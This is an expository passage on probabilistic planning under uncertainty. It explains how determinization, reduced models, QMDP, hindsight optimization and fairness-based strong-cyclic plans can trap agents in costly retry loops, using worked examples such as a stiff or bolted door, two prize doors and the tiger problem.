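Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, examined which problems a replanner like this can't be expected to solve well. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their work, lists three conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's actions must affect which path it follows. There must also be a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, at a point where either could still lead to the goal. If a problem meets all three conditions, determinization discards information the planner needs.

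A simple example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Because a safe descent is more likely than a fall, most-likely-outcome determinization treats climbing down as safe. Climbing down also takes fewer actions than calling for help and then using the ladder, so the planner chooses it. All-outcomes determinization leads to the same choice if every action costs 1. Replanning can't correct the mistake after a fatal fall.

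A third version of the model gets this example right. It includes every outcome as a separate action and gives each one a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Climbing then has a weight of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while calling for help has a weight of −ln 1 = 0. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to go exactly as intended.

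The logarithmic model is too cautious when a failure does no harm. Suppose a door opens nine times in ten, so that pushing until it opens costs 1.11 on average, while a detour that always works costs 8. In the model, a push costs 0.11 and the detour costs nothing, so the robot would take the detour. The model gives a failed push the same weight as an equally likely fall from the roof, although the robot can simply push again.

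The stiff door doesn't meet the third condition because it has no dead end, and a robot that keeps pushing will eventually get in. If only reaching the goal matters, FF-Replan makes no mistake there, although it takes 10 where 8 would have been enough. The conditions also apply to a problem as the full model describes it, so they can't be used to identify a door whose bolt the model omits.

### Allowing for a limited number of failures

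In *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2014) proposed a range of models between determinization and the full model. Their 2019 article developed the idea further, and its notation is used here in slightly simplified form. A reduced model divides the outcomes of each action into primary outcomes, which can happen any number of times, and exceptions, which can happen at most k times in a plan.

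To keep count, the model adds a number j to each state. This is how many more exceptions the plan allows for, and it starts at k. While j is above 0, every outcome keeps its true probability, and each exception lowers j by 1. When j reaches 0, the model assumes that no more exceptions can occur. It sets their probability to zero and scales up the probabilities of the primary outcomes so that they add up to 1. If outcome i of action a has probability p_i, and P is the total probability of the action's primary outcomes, the probabilities in the reduced model are:

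| Exceptions still allowed | Type of outcome | Probability | New value of j |
|---|---|---|---|
| j > 0 | primary | p_i | j |
| j > 0 | exception | p_i | j − 1 |
| j = 0 | primary | p_i / P | 0 |
| j = 0 | exception | 0 | – |

When k = 0 and each action has one primary outcome, the model is an ordinary determinization. The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 is an example, with the most likely outcome as the primary one. All-outcomes determinization falls outside this range of models because it turns each outcome of an action into a separate action and lets the planner choose among them.

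The counter can make planning easier even though it multiplies the number of states by k + 1. A good planning algorithm examines only the states that its plans might reach, and ruling out further exceptions can remove most of those.

More than k exceptions may actually happen, so Pineda and Zilberstein have the agent replan. When j reaches 0, the agent executes the next action of its current plan and meanwhile computes a new plan that covers every state the action might lead to, including those that result from another exception. When the action finishes, the agent switches to the new plan and resets j to k.

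*Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, by Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, uses a similar limit. A K-resilient plan guarantees that the agent can reach its goal, replanning if necessary, as long as no more than K failures occur.

### What the reset does at the door

At the stiff door, let the primary outcome be that the door opens and the exception be that it stays shut. Let W_j be the cost that the reduced model predicts for pushing when it still allows j failures. With none left, the next push is certain to work, so W_0 = 1. Otherwise the robot pays for one push and, with chance 0.9, continues with one failure fewer:

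$$W_j=1+0.9\,W_{j-1},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W_k=\frac{1-0.9^{\,k+1}}{0.1}$$

The planner compares this figure with 8.

| Failures allowed (k) | Predicted cost of pushing | Choice | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | push | 10 |
| 1 | 1.90 | push | 10 |
| 2 | 2.71 | push | 10 |
| 5 | 4.69 | push | 10 |
| 14 | 7.94 | push | 10 |
| 15 | 8.15 | detour | 8 |

Each increase in k, the number of failures the planner allows for, improves the prediction, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change until k reaches 15.

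The robot keeps pushing because the counter resets. With k = 2, the model at first predicts a cost of 2.71. After one failure it predicts 1.90, and after two it predicts 1, because the plan has used up its allowance of failures and the model treats the third push as certain to work. If that push fails as well, the robot switches to the new plan, the counter returns to 2 and the prediction returns to 2.71. The true expected cost of continuing to push is 10 throughout. Within each plan, the predictions become more optimistic after each failure, as in the gambler's fallacy.

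The counter only limits how far ahead the model includes failures. Unlike the chain of failure-counting states described earlier, it doesn't lower the chance of success after a failure.

Increasing k can therefore correct only the error that the reduction introduced. As k grows, the predicted cost approaches the full model's prediction, which is 10 at the stiff door. With the original model's chance of 0.5, the predicted cost would approach 2, so no value of k would make the robot leave a bolted door.

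### Computing the true cost of a reduced model

Pineda and Zilberstein show how to calculate the exact expected cost when an agent plans with a reduced model, replans as described above and acts in the world of the full model. They first solve the reduced model for every combination of state and counter j, which fixes an action for each. To model what happens when the agent takes those actions, they use the reduced model's probabilities while j is above 0, since these are already the true ones. When j is 0, they use the full model's probabilities and reset j to k. Because every action is fixed, the result is a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with known probabilities, and solving a set of linear equations gives its expected cost.

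For the door with k = 2, let x_j be the true expected cost of pushing when the counter is at j. The predicted and true costs satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}W_2&=1+0.9\,W_1 &\qquad x_2&=1+0.9\,x_1\\ W_1&=1+0.9\,W_0 & x_1&=1+0.9\,x_0\\ W_0&=1 & x_0&=1+0.9\,x_2\end{aligned}$$

Only the last line differs. The third push always works on the left, but on the right it usually fails and the robot starts again with a new plan. This changes the answer from 2.71 to 10.

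The method lets researchers compare reduced models without the random error of simulation. An agent could not use it while acting, because for any k above 0, solving the reduced model for every state and counter takes more work than solving the original problem. Pineda and Zilberstein therefore use it on small problems to find out which simplifications work, then apply those simplifications to larger ones.

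The result is also exact only if the full model is right. If the door were bolted, the calculation would still give a cost of 10.

Simulation can show with less computation that a plan will cost more than the planner estimates. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that tries each possible next action in the full model, lets FF-Replan choose all later actions, and averages the length of many runs. They report that it did significantly better than FF-Replan alone on a version of Blocksworld in which blocks can explode. At the stiff door, a robot using this method would find that pushing costs about 10 and that the detour, if it is a single action, costs 8, so it would take the detour. If the detour consists of eight separate moves, however, FF-Replan would estimate after the first move that going on costs 7 and returning to push the door costs 2, so it would turn back. The simulated cost of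 setting out on the detour would then be about 12, compared with 10 for pushing, and the robot would stay at the door.

### A car that waits to be nudged

Pineda and Zilberstein used the exact calculation to compare models on three simulated racetracks. At each move the car can change its speed by at most one unit in each of two directions. It can slip, as on the track described earlier, and it also has a small chance of accelerating by one unit too much or too little in one direction. The researchers looked for the best determinization and the best model with up to two primary outcomes per action, both with k = 0. They also used 1,000 simulated runs to estimate the cost of planning with an all-outcomes determinization. The table gives the percentage by which each model's cost exceeded the optimal cost.

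| Track | States | Best determinization | Best two-outcome model | All-outcomes determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9.22 | 5.40 | 126.8 |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28.18 | 7.42 | 118.6 |
| Large | 24,587 | 48.91 | 11.53 | 102.8 |

Considering a second outcome made a large difference on the two bigger tracks, even though the planner still ignored the rest. The all-outcomes planner, however, more than doubled the cost on every track.

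This happens because of the action that keeps the car's speed unchanged. The small error in acceleration makes this action occasionally nudge the car in one direction or another. All-outcomes determinization treats each of these nudges as a reliable action that takes one move, the same as accelerating on purpose. A planner can therefore choose never to accelerate and rely on nudges to reach the finish. When the nudge doesn't come, nothing in the model has changed, so the planner can make the same choice again. Each nudge has a real chance of happening, so the car eventually gets moving after a long delay instead of being stuck in an endless loop.

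Adding detail to the model doesn't always help. On the earlier track with 34,897 states, Pineda and Zilberstein found that adding a second outcome for some of the actions lowered the cost for two of the three finishing points they tested and raised it slightly for the third. With a single primary outcome, allowing three exceptions brought the cost within 1 percent of the optimum for all three, but for one of them planning took about a fifth longer than with the full model. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) also note in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that one can construct problems in which allowing more exceptions (a larger k) leads to worse plans.

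### Expecting a flat tyre

An unrealistic model can still lead to the best decisions. In Little and Thiebaux's triangle-tireworld problem, a car crosses a triangular network of locations and may get a flat tyre on any move. The chance is 40 percent in the domain file in Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 paper. Some locations have a spare tyre, and the car is stranded if it gets a flat anywhere else. Only one path to the goal has spares at every location.

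There are two possible determinizations, one in which the tyre never goes flat and one in which it goes flat on every move. Pineda and Zilberstein tested both on ten problems of increasing size, with 50 trials each. With the no-flat model, which uses the more likely outcome, the car reached the goal in 30 trials on the first problem, 10 on the second, 4 on the third and none on the rest. With the always-flat model, it reached the goal in all 50 trials on each of the first nine problems and in 28 on the tenth, where the planner ran out of time.

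In a model where every move causes a flat tyre, any location without a spare is a dead end, so the planner has to choose the one path with spares throughout. This assumption greatly overstates the danger, but the resulting policy is optimal for problems of every size.

Assuming the worst isn't a good general rule, though. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that it performs poorly on the racetrack and would leave the planner with no way to reach the goal in the travel problem with the "complete" actions. They found no simple rule for choosing which outcomes to keep, so they try every determinization on the smallest problem in a domain, simulate the results and use the best one for the larger problems. The search took about two minutes at most. It chose the flat-tyre outcome in triangle-tireworld and success for every "complete" action in the travel domain, and the planner then solved every trial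 in both.

This wasn't enough in the version of Blocksworld with exploding blocks, where a block may destroy whatever the agent puts it on. With the best determinization and k = 0, the planner succeeded at least once on only three of the ten problems. With k = 3, it succeeded in 252 of 500 trials, compared with 187 and 200 for the two versions of FF-Replan. Looking ahead to a few failures helps when a single failure can be fatal, because the planner can detect the danger before it acts.

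One of their small examples shows why it is hard to improve a model one outcome at a time. Actions A and B each cost 1. A leads to a further cost of 10 with probability 0.9 or 100 with probability 0.1, so its average total cost is 20. B leads to a further cost of 5 or 95 with equal probability, so its average total cost is 51. Suppose the model contains only A's bad outcome and B's good outcome. The predicted costs are then 101 for A and 6 for B, and the planner chooses B. Adding A's good outcome corrects A's predicted cost to 20, but the planner still chooses B because its predicted cost is still 6. The planner switches to A only when the model also includes B's bad outcome. Similarly, modeling the detour more accurately wouldn't make the robot leave the door if the model still made pushing look better than it is.

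### When determinization is good enough

The main argument for determinization is speed, which matters most when the agent has to act while it plans. Pineda and Zilberstein gave their planners a fixed time before each move on the racetrack, from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds. With up to 0.2 seconds, a model with one primary outcome and one allowed exception gave the best results. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per move to do about as well. Planning with a pure determinization was nearly instant, but extra time didn't improve the results because the model included no other outcomes to plan for.

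The time saved by fast planning can also be lost if the agent has to stop and replan often. In their 2014 experiments, Pineda and Zilberstein added planning time to the cost of the drive, counting each move as one second. The determinized planner had no action ready when something unexpected happened, so the car had to stop to replan. Its total cost was lower than a full-model planner's for only one of three finishing points. A planner whose model allowed for one exception had a lower cost than both for all three, and stayed within 4 percent of the best possible cost.

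For an action with independent failures, it is easy to calculate how much determinization can cost. Suppose that a push costs 1 and works with chance p, and that a reliable alternative costs d. The all-outcomes planner pushes whenever d is greater than 1. Pushing is actually the better choice only if d is greater than 1/p. The planner therefore makes a mistake only when d lies between 1 and 1/p, and the extra cost is

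$$\frac1p-d\;<\;\frac1p-1=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a door that opens nine times in ten, the loss is less than 0.12, however long the detour is. The limit is 1 for a door that opens half the time and 9 for the stiff door. The low limit for reliable actions explains much of FF-Replan's success in Blocksworld and Boxworld, where most actions work and failures are easy to repair. The limit rises steeply as p approaches zero, and for a bolted door, where p is zero, the loss has no limit.

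## Planning as if the answer were about to be known

A planner can keep every probability in its model, update its belief correctly and still get caught in a retry loop if it uses QMDP or hindsight optimization. Both of these common shortcuts value an action as if the agent will know everything relevant after taking it.

The shortcuts exist because planning over beliefs takes so much computation. Exact methods describe the value of a belief with a set of linear functions, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the number of functions that one step of the calculation can produce. With three actions, four possible observations and ten functions to start from, one step can produce 3·10⁴, or 30,000, functions, and the next step starts from those.

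### QMDP

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP. The planner first solves an easier problem in which the agent can always see the state. This gives Q*(s,a), the total reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. (The quantities here are rewards, so higher is better.) If the agent's belief gives state s the probability b(s), the planner scores each action by the average

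$$Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

and picks the action with the highest score. The first action has to be the same for every state in the sum, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Every later action is hidden inside Q*, where it can depend on the state. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) puts it, the method supposes that all partial observability disappears after a single step. The planner can compute Q* beforehand by ordinary value iteration, which leaves only a weighted average to work out while the agent acts.

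### Hindsight optimization

Hindsight optimization works with sampled futures. A future fixes in advance how every chance event will turn out, as if someone had rolled all the dice beforehand. Nothing in it is uncertain, so a classical planner can solve it quickly. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, built a planner on this idea that outperformed FF-Replan on many problems. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, set out the steps:

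1. Sample a number of futures.
2. For each available action and each state it could lead to, find a plan from that state in every sampled future.
3. Average the costs of those plans and use the averages to work out the expected cost of the action.
4. Return the action with the lowest expected cost.

Unlike FF-Replan, this method uses the probabilities. An outcome with a 10 percent chance occurs in about 10 percent of the futures.

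If the agent can't see the state, each future also fixes the hidden state. QMDP plans as if the agent will know the state after its first action, and hindsight optimization plans as if it will also know how later chance events turn out. Hindsight estimates are therefore at least as optimistic as QMDP's, and Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) note in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* that QMDP gives the tighter upper bound on the true value.

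The stiff door, which opens on one push in ten, separates the two. The robot can see its state there, so QMDP makes no error. It puts the cost of pushing once, with the detour to follow if the door stays shut, at 1 + 0.9·8 = 8.2, and takes the detour for 8. In a hindsight future, however, the robot knows how many pushes the door will need. It pushes if that number is below 8 and otherwise takes the detour, which costs on average

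$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^7\approx 5.70$$

The planner therefore values a push at 1 + 0.9·5.70 ≈ 6.13, which is less than 8. The robot pushes, and after a failure the calculation comes out the same, so it keeps pushing until the door opens, at a true average cost of 10.

### Two doors and a reason to wait

Suppose a prize of 100 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the wrong door ends the episode without the prize. The agent can also wait, which gives a reward of -1 and reveals nothing.

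| Action | Value if the prize is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Open right | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 99 | 99 | 99 | 49 at best |

Both methods produce the averages in the fourth column, so the agent waits. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so its belief correctly stays at 50:50. The planner repeats the calculation, gets 99 again, and the agent waits forever. The 49 in the last column is what the agent would get by waiting once and then opening a door.

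In each imagined future, the agent knows whether the prize is on the left or the right, so it waits and then opens the correct door. The real agent could follow either plan, but it doesn't know which one to choose. The planner has in effect given it a 100 percent chance of choosing correctly after a wait, when the true chance is 50 percent. This success probability is illusory even though the model and the belief are both correct.

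In mathematical terms, the planner has taken a maximum and an average in the wrong order:

$$\sum_s b(s)\max_a Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

On the left, someone looks behind the doors and then chooses the best action for each state, while on the right the agent must choose one action for all states. If the agent can only choose which door to open, the left side is 100 and the right side is 50. The planner uses 100 as the value of the situation after waiting.

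Discounting doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.95, each reward counts for 5 percent less with every step of delay. The planner now values waiting at −1 + 0.95·100 = 94, still well above 50. An agent that waits forever actually gets

$$-1-0.95-0.95^2-\dots=-\frac{1}{1-0.95}=-20$$

The agent can get stuck in this loop even when it is almost sure where the prize is. If it assigns probability b to the prize being on the left, opening the left door is worth 100b. Without discounting, that beats waiting only when b is above 0.99, so an agent that is 98 percent sure the prize is there would still wait forever. With the discount, it would need to be more than 94 percent sure before opening the door. A large enough penalty for waiting would end the loop, but at even odds and without discounting, the penalty would have to reach 50.

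An agent that uses hindsight optimization with a small sample can stop waiting by chance. If all the sampled futures have the prize behind the same door, opening that door scores 100 and the agent opens it. With ten fresh samples for every decision, this happens once in 512 decisions, so the agent waits 511 times on average before opening a door, and its chance of finding the prize is still 50 percent, as it was at the start.

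### The tiger problem

Arora and colleagues analyse a well-known puzzle with the same layout. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and opening the other door gives a reward of 100. In their version, opening the tiger's door gives 0, and the agent can listen first, which reveals for certain where the tiger is but reduces its reward by 1. Listening and then opening the other door therefore gives 99.

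Arora and colleagues argue that planners such as QMDP never listen for the tiger, because they assume its location is about to be known, which would make listening pointless. The agent opens a door at random instead. They report that this choice has an estimated value of 100 but an actual value of 50.

But their own formula for choosing an action scores each door at 50 and listening at 99, so a planner that followed it would listen. The 100 is the value of the problem when the tiger's location is known, not the score for opening a door blindly.

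The formula gives listening the right score for the wrong reason. It would also give 99 to waiting in silence, because it ignores what an action reveals. Suppose the agent can do either, with a penalty of 2 for listening and 1 for waiting. Listening now scores 98 and waiting 99, so the agent waits forever, even though listening would have revealed the answer.

Arora and colleagues' conclusion does hold for planners that consider only actions an all-knowing agent would take. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues use such a filter to save computation. Their planner first solves the sampled futures from the current state, then evaluates only the actions that begin at least one of the resulting plans. The best plan never begins with waiting, so at the two doors this filter would stop the loop and the agent would open a door at once, which is the best it can do. But the filter also excludes listening, so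 in the tiger problem the agent would get 50 instead of 99.

Yoon, Ruml and colleagues give an example in which the filter excludes the best action even though the agent can see everything. One action is sure to lead to the goal but needs an extra step. Each of N risky actions reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. In almost every sampled future, at least one risky action succeeds, and the planner starts with one that does because it is given the outcomes in advance. With ten risky actions, the plan starts with the safe action in only 1 future in 1,024.

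Arora and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a drone searches a grid of nine cells for a car and earns 100 for reaching the right cell. Each move carries a penalty of 1. Climbing to view the whole grid reveals the car's location but carries a penalty of 2. A planner that expects to know the location after any action has no reason to accept the larger penalty, so the drone sets off without knowing where the car is. It can't search for long, because the episode ends when its penalties total more than five.

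Planning on the opposite assumption, that the agent will never observe anything, underestimates the value of information. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that this gives a lower bound on the true value. In the two-door problem, this method correctly values waiting at 49, but it also values listening at 49, so the agent would face the tiger without listening.

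### A loss that grows with time

The same optimism can also make an agent lose a little reward in every round of a repeated task. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* with an example of three boxes that arrive one after another. The agent may accept only one and must decide on each box before seeing its contents. The first box contains an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. The other two each contain an amount drawn the same way between 0 and 0.9, averaging 0.45.

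The best policy is to accept the first box and collect 0.5. A hindsight planner rejects it, because in each future it imagines, the agent knows what the last two boxes contain and takes the better one, which is worth 0.6 on average. The real agent has to choose between those two boxes without seeing inside, and gets 0.45.

The agent loses 0.05 per round compared with the best policy, so its total loss, called regret, is 0.05·T after T rounds. More rounds don't help because the planner's probabilities are already correct.

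A planner that overrated every action by the same amount would still choose the best one, so Sinclair and colleagues define the *hindsight bias* as the overestimate for the chosen action minus the overestimate for the best action. They prove that the total regret is at most the sum of these biases over the states the agent visits. In the first step of the box problem, the planner overrates rejection by 0.15 and values acceptance correctly, so the bias is 0.15 and the actual loss of 0.05 is within the limit. The limit can also be far above the actual loss. At the two doors, each wait has a bias of 50, but the agent loses only 1 by waiting.

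### When the assumption does little harm

QMDP is exact when the agent can see the state, and it often does well when useful information arrives whatever the agent does. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it calls policies derived from QMDP inherently suboptimal because they ignore the value of gathering information.

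The door that may have a bolt shows why. As before, half of all doors are bolted and an unbolted one opens with chance 0.4 per push. A robot that knew the door was unbolted would push until it opened, at an average cost of 2.5. One that knew about the bolt would take the detour, so a push would only add 1 to its cost, making 9. If b is the probability that the door is unbolted, QMDP puts the cost of a push at

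$$2.5\,b+9\,(1-b)$$

This is below 8 as long as b is above about 0.154. After three failed pushes b is 0.178 and after four it is 0.115, so the robot pushes at most four times, two more than the best policy allows, and then takes the detour. QMDP overrates the later pushes because its calculation assumes that each one will settle whether there is a bolt. Even so, its average cost is 7.61, compared with 7.24 for the best policy and 8 for going straight to the detour. The robot doesn't loop forever, because every failed push gives it evidence that it didn't have to plan for.

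Many resource problems have this form. The cloud operators in Sinclair and colleagues' study have to assign incoming jobs to servers without knowing what customers will request next, and their choices have little effect on those requests. In a simpler test, an employer sees 100 applicants one at a time and hires up to 60. The hindsight rule scored a total of 49.85, against 49.90 for the best possible policy and 38.76 for hiring the first 60. In an airline booking problem with 100 requests, it scored 37.27 against a best possible 39.03. Sinclair and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind, such as packing randomly arriving items into bins, the regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts.

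They also trained a neural network on hindsight values and tested it in simulation with 44 days of real requests from five groups of servers. In all five groups, the network needed fewer machines on average than the rule then in use. The savings ranged from 0.02 to 3.20 machines and were statistically significant in three groups.

It isn't enough for the uncertainty to be outside the agent's control, however, because the agent must also learn the answer in time to use it. The agent can't affect what is in the three boxes, but it learns their contents too late, whereas the employer sees each applicant before deciding.

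Information can also come as a by-product of useful work. Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, trained robots to explore unknown places by imitating a planner that had the full map. The resulting policies collected up to 39 percent more reward than leading hand-designed rules. The robot took a new measurement at every place it visited and was rewarded for uncovering new surfaces, so it didn't have to give up reward to gain information. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search*, use a similar approach to decide which parts of a possible route to check for obstacles. They acknowledge that the error can be large, and is hard to quantify, in problems that require a lot of active information gathering.

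### Planning with only the knowledge the agent will have

The loop at the two doors disappears if the planner values each action by the belief the agent will hold afterwards. Let R(b,a) be the average immediate reward of action a under belief b, and let b′ be the updated belief after observation o. With discount factor γ (which is 1 if there is no discounting), the value of an action is

$$Q(b,a)=R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')$$

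where V(b′) is the value of the best action at b′. Waiting leaves the belief at 50:50, where the best the agent can do is open a door for 50. Without discounting, waiting is therefore worth 49, and the agent opens a door immediately. If it can listen, it will be certain of the tiger's location afterwards, so listening is worth −1 + 100 = 99. The planner doesn't need a separate rule for gathering information, since, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, planning over beliefs draws no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gain information.

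Sampling can reduce the computation this requires. Olsen (2011), in *POND-Hindsight*, also sampled futures, but sampled what the agent would observe and had the planner reason about the resulting beliefs. In such a future, waiting at the two doors still leaves the agent unsure which door to open. The planner finished in the middle of six entrants in a 2011 competition. Olsen attributed its failures to a greedy search that followed a sometimes misleading estimate of the distance to the goal.

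The other remedy keeps the imagined futures but requires the agent to take the same action in those it can't yet tell apart. Researchers call this a non-anticipativity constraint. After waiting, the agent still can't tell whether the prize is on the left or the right, so it has to open the same door in both futures. It wins 100 in one and 0 in the other, which makes waiting worth −1 + 50 = 49. After listening, it can tell the two futures apart, so the constraint no longer applies and it can open a different door in each. Branching plans in learned world models apply the same principle.

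Hindsight optimization gets much of its speed from solving each future separately, but the constraint ties the futures together. Progressive hedging starts by solving them separately, then repeatedly adjusts the solutions until they agree. Sinclair and colleagues found this method intractable for problems as large as theirs. They also note that its guarantees are weak when the problem isn't convex, which roughly means that a series of small improvements can end at a solution that isn't the best one.

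Another method, information relaxation, lets the imagined agent know the future but subtracts a penalty for using that knowledge. At the two doors, the penalty could be the prize behind the chosen door minus the 50 that the agent would expect without that knowledge. Opening the correct door then yields 100 − 50 = 50, and opening the wrong one yields 0 + 50 = 50. Waiting first lowers this to 49, so the planner opens a door at once. The penalty is easy to work out with only two doors and one prize, but in larger problems someone has to design it by hand, and the futures must still be quick to solve with the penalty included.

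## When repeated attempts are certain to end

Some planners come with a proof that the agent will reach its goal. One kind of proof assumes fairness, meaning that an action tried often enough will produce each of its possible outcomes. Another assumes that the agent learns something from every failure and has only a limited amount to learn. If a door is bolted, the fairness assumption is false, and a robot following a plan proven correct under that assumption can push the door forever.

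### Strong and strong-cyclic plans

Fairness proofs usually concern fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. A FOND model lists each action's possible outcomes without probabilities, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, write F(a,s) for the set of states that action a may lead to from state s. For the door, F(push, *outside*) contains both *inside* and *outside*, while F(detour, *outside*) contains only *inside*.

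A policy is a strong solution if every run that follows it reaches the goal, so the number of steps has a fixed limit. "Take the detour" is strong. A policy is strong-cyclic if, from every state it may lead to, some run under the same policy reaches the goal. This allows retries. "Push whenever outside" is strong-cyclic because a push may lead inside, but it isn't strong because the door may stay shut after any number of pushes.

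*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes a weaker class, optimistic plans, in which each action needs only one outcome that leads towards the goal, even if another outcome is a dead end. Walking straight across the thin ice is an optimistic plan but not a strong-cyclic one, because an agent that has fallen through can't get out. The paper recommends optimistic plans for problems where no strategy can rule out a dead end.

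A strong-cyclic policy relies on fair outcomes. Rodriguez and colleagues call a run fair if every state that occurs infinitely often in it is followed infinitely often by each possible outcome of the action taken there. A policy is strong-cyclic exactly when every fair run reaches the goal. Suppose a fair run of such a policy never reached the goal. The model has finitely many states, so some state would recur infinitely often. By fairness, every state that can follow it would also recur infinitely often, as would every state that can follow those, and so on. Because the policy is strong-cyclic, the goal would be among these states, which contradicts the assumption.

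The same result links fairness to probability. *Qualitative Numerical Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) explains that a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 in an MDP is strong-cyclic in the FOND model that lists every outcome with a probability above zero. The size of the probability makes no difference, so a policy of pushing a door until it opens is strong-cyclic whether the door opens half the time or once in 1,000 pushes.

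### A die and a bolted door

Fairness is a reasonable assumption about a die, so the strong-cyclic plan "keep rolling until a six comes up" works. The chance of still waiting for a six is 2.6 percent after 20 rolls and about 0.01 percent after 50.

The door model lists two outcomes for a push because some doors open and others don't. But at any one door, the bolt determines the outcome of every push. If the door is bolted, the only possible run is *outside*, *outside*, *outside*, without end. This run is unfair by the definition above, so the proof excludes it.

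The error arises because the coarse model merges the states *outside, bolted* and *outside, unbolted* into *outside*. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2018) gives a rule for building such models in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming. Under this rule, one merged state can lead to another if any of the original states inside it can. The merged model therefore contains every real run, along with spurious runs that switch between the original states partway through. For example, in one such run the robot pushes the door three times, and the door is bolted for the first two pushes but unbolted for the third.

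Spurious runs don't invalidate a strong plan, because if every run in the merged model reaches the goal, every real run does too. Saribatur and Eiter use merged models to check whether a policy can fail. In their example, a robot searches a grid with unknown obstacles for a missing person and heads for the farthest point until it sees them. On a 64-by-64 grid, a direct search for a failing run exceeded the available time or memory. Merging the cells into four regions made it easy to find candidate failures, but one of them was spurious. In that run, the robot moves to the north-east region without finding anyone, when the actual policy would have sent it north-west. Spurious failures like this take time to rule out, but they don't hide real ones.

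Strong-cyclic plans are vulnerable to spurious runs because the definition requires only that some run lead from each state to the goal, and that run may be spurious. A plan that is strong-cyclic in the coarse model can therefore loop in the world. A strong plan cannot loop if the model includes every outcome that can really occur and never merges goal states with other states.

### A model that records only whether a count is zero

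The same error occurs in qualitative numerical planning, where researchers have worked out how to correct it. Planning with exact numbers is undecidable in general, so no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Qualitative planning avoids this by recording only whether each number is zero. Increasing a number makes it positive, but decreasing it may leave it positive or bring it to zero, so the model lists both outcomes for a decrease.

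A policy may use only these coarse facts, so one policy can cover problems of every size. In an example from Bonet and Geffner, a robot has to remove all the blocks stacked on a particular block. If its gripper is empty and blocks remain, it picks one up. If it is holding a block, it puts it down somewhere else. These two rules work for any number of blocks.

Suppose the robot puts each block back on the pile instead. If it starts with three blocks, the count goes 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on forever. But in the coarse model each pick-up may leave the pile empty, so this policy is also strong-cyclic and, under ordinary fairness, certain to finish. The policy does finish if the pile starts with one block. The coarse model treats every pile as if one pick-up might empty it, just as the door model treats every door as if it might open.

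Bonet and Geffner instead rule out an endless run only if some count goes down infinitely often and up only finitely often. Such a run can't happen if each decrease removes at least a minimum amount ε or brings the count to zero. After the last increase, the count has some value X, so it can decrease at most X/ε more times, rounded up. For blocks, ε is 1. The minimum is necessary because a robot that removes half of the remaining sand each time never empties the box.

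A policy fails if it allows any endless run that the condition doesn't rule out. The robot that puts its blocks back raises the count infinitely often, so its endless run isn't ruled out and its policy fails.

The SIEVE procedure checks whether a policy is certain to end. It looks for a group of states that the agent might cycle through forever. If some steps within the group lower a count and none raise it, the agent can't keep taking those steps, so SIEVE deletes them. It repeats this until no cycles remain, which means the policy always ends, or until it can delete nothing more.

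Suppose a robot unloads crates from a van and shelves everything in one crate before opening the next. Opening a crate lowers the number of crates and raises the number of loose items, while shelving lowers the number of items. At first SIEVE can delete only the crate-opening steps, because the number of items goes both up and down. Once those steps are gone, nothing raises the number of items, so SIEVE can delete the shelving steps too. No cycle remains, so the robot is certain to finish, although the number of steps depends on what is in the crates. For the robot that puts its blocks back, the only cycle both lowers and raises the one count involved, so SIEVE deletes nothing.

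### Choosing which actions are fair

Strong-cyclic and qualitative planners each have one fairness assumption built in, so a user can't make one assumption about a die and another about a door. Rodriguez and colleagues put the assumptions in the problem description. Each has the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. Under it, if an agent takes an action from A infinitely often in some state, and takes actions from B only finitely often, then each possible outcome of the action from A follows that state infinitely often. An action that no assumption covers is adversarial, meaning its outcomes may be as unhelpful as possible forever.

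| Type of planning | Actions in A | Actions in B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | no assumptions | no assumptions |
| Strong-cyclic | all actions with more than one outcome | none |
| Qualitative numerical | for each count, those that lower it | those that raise it |

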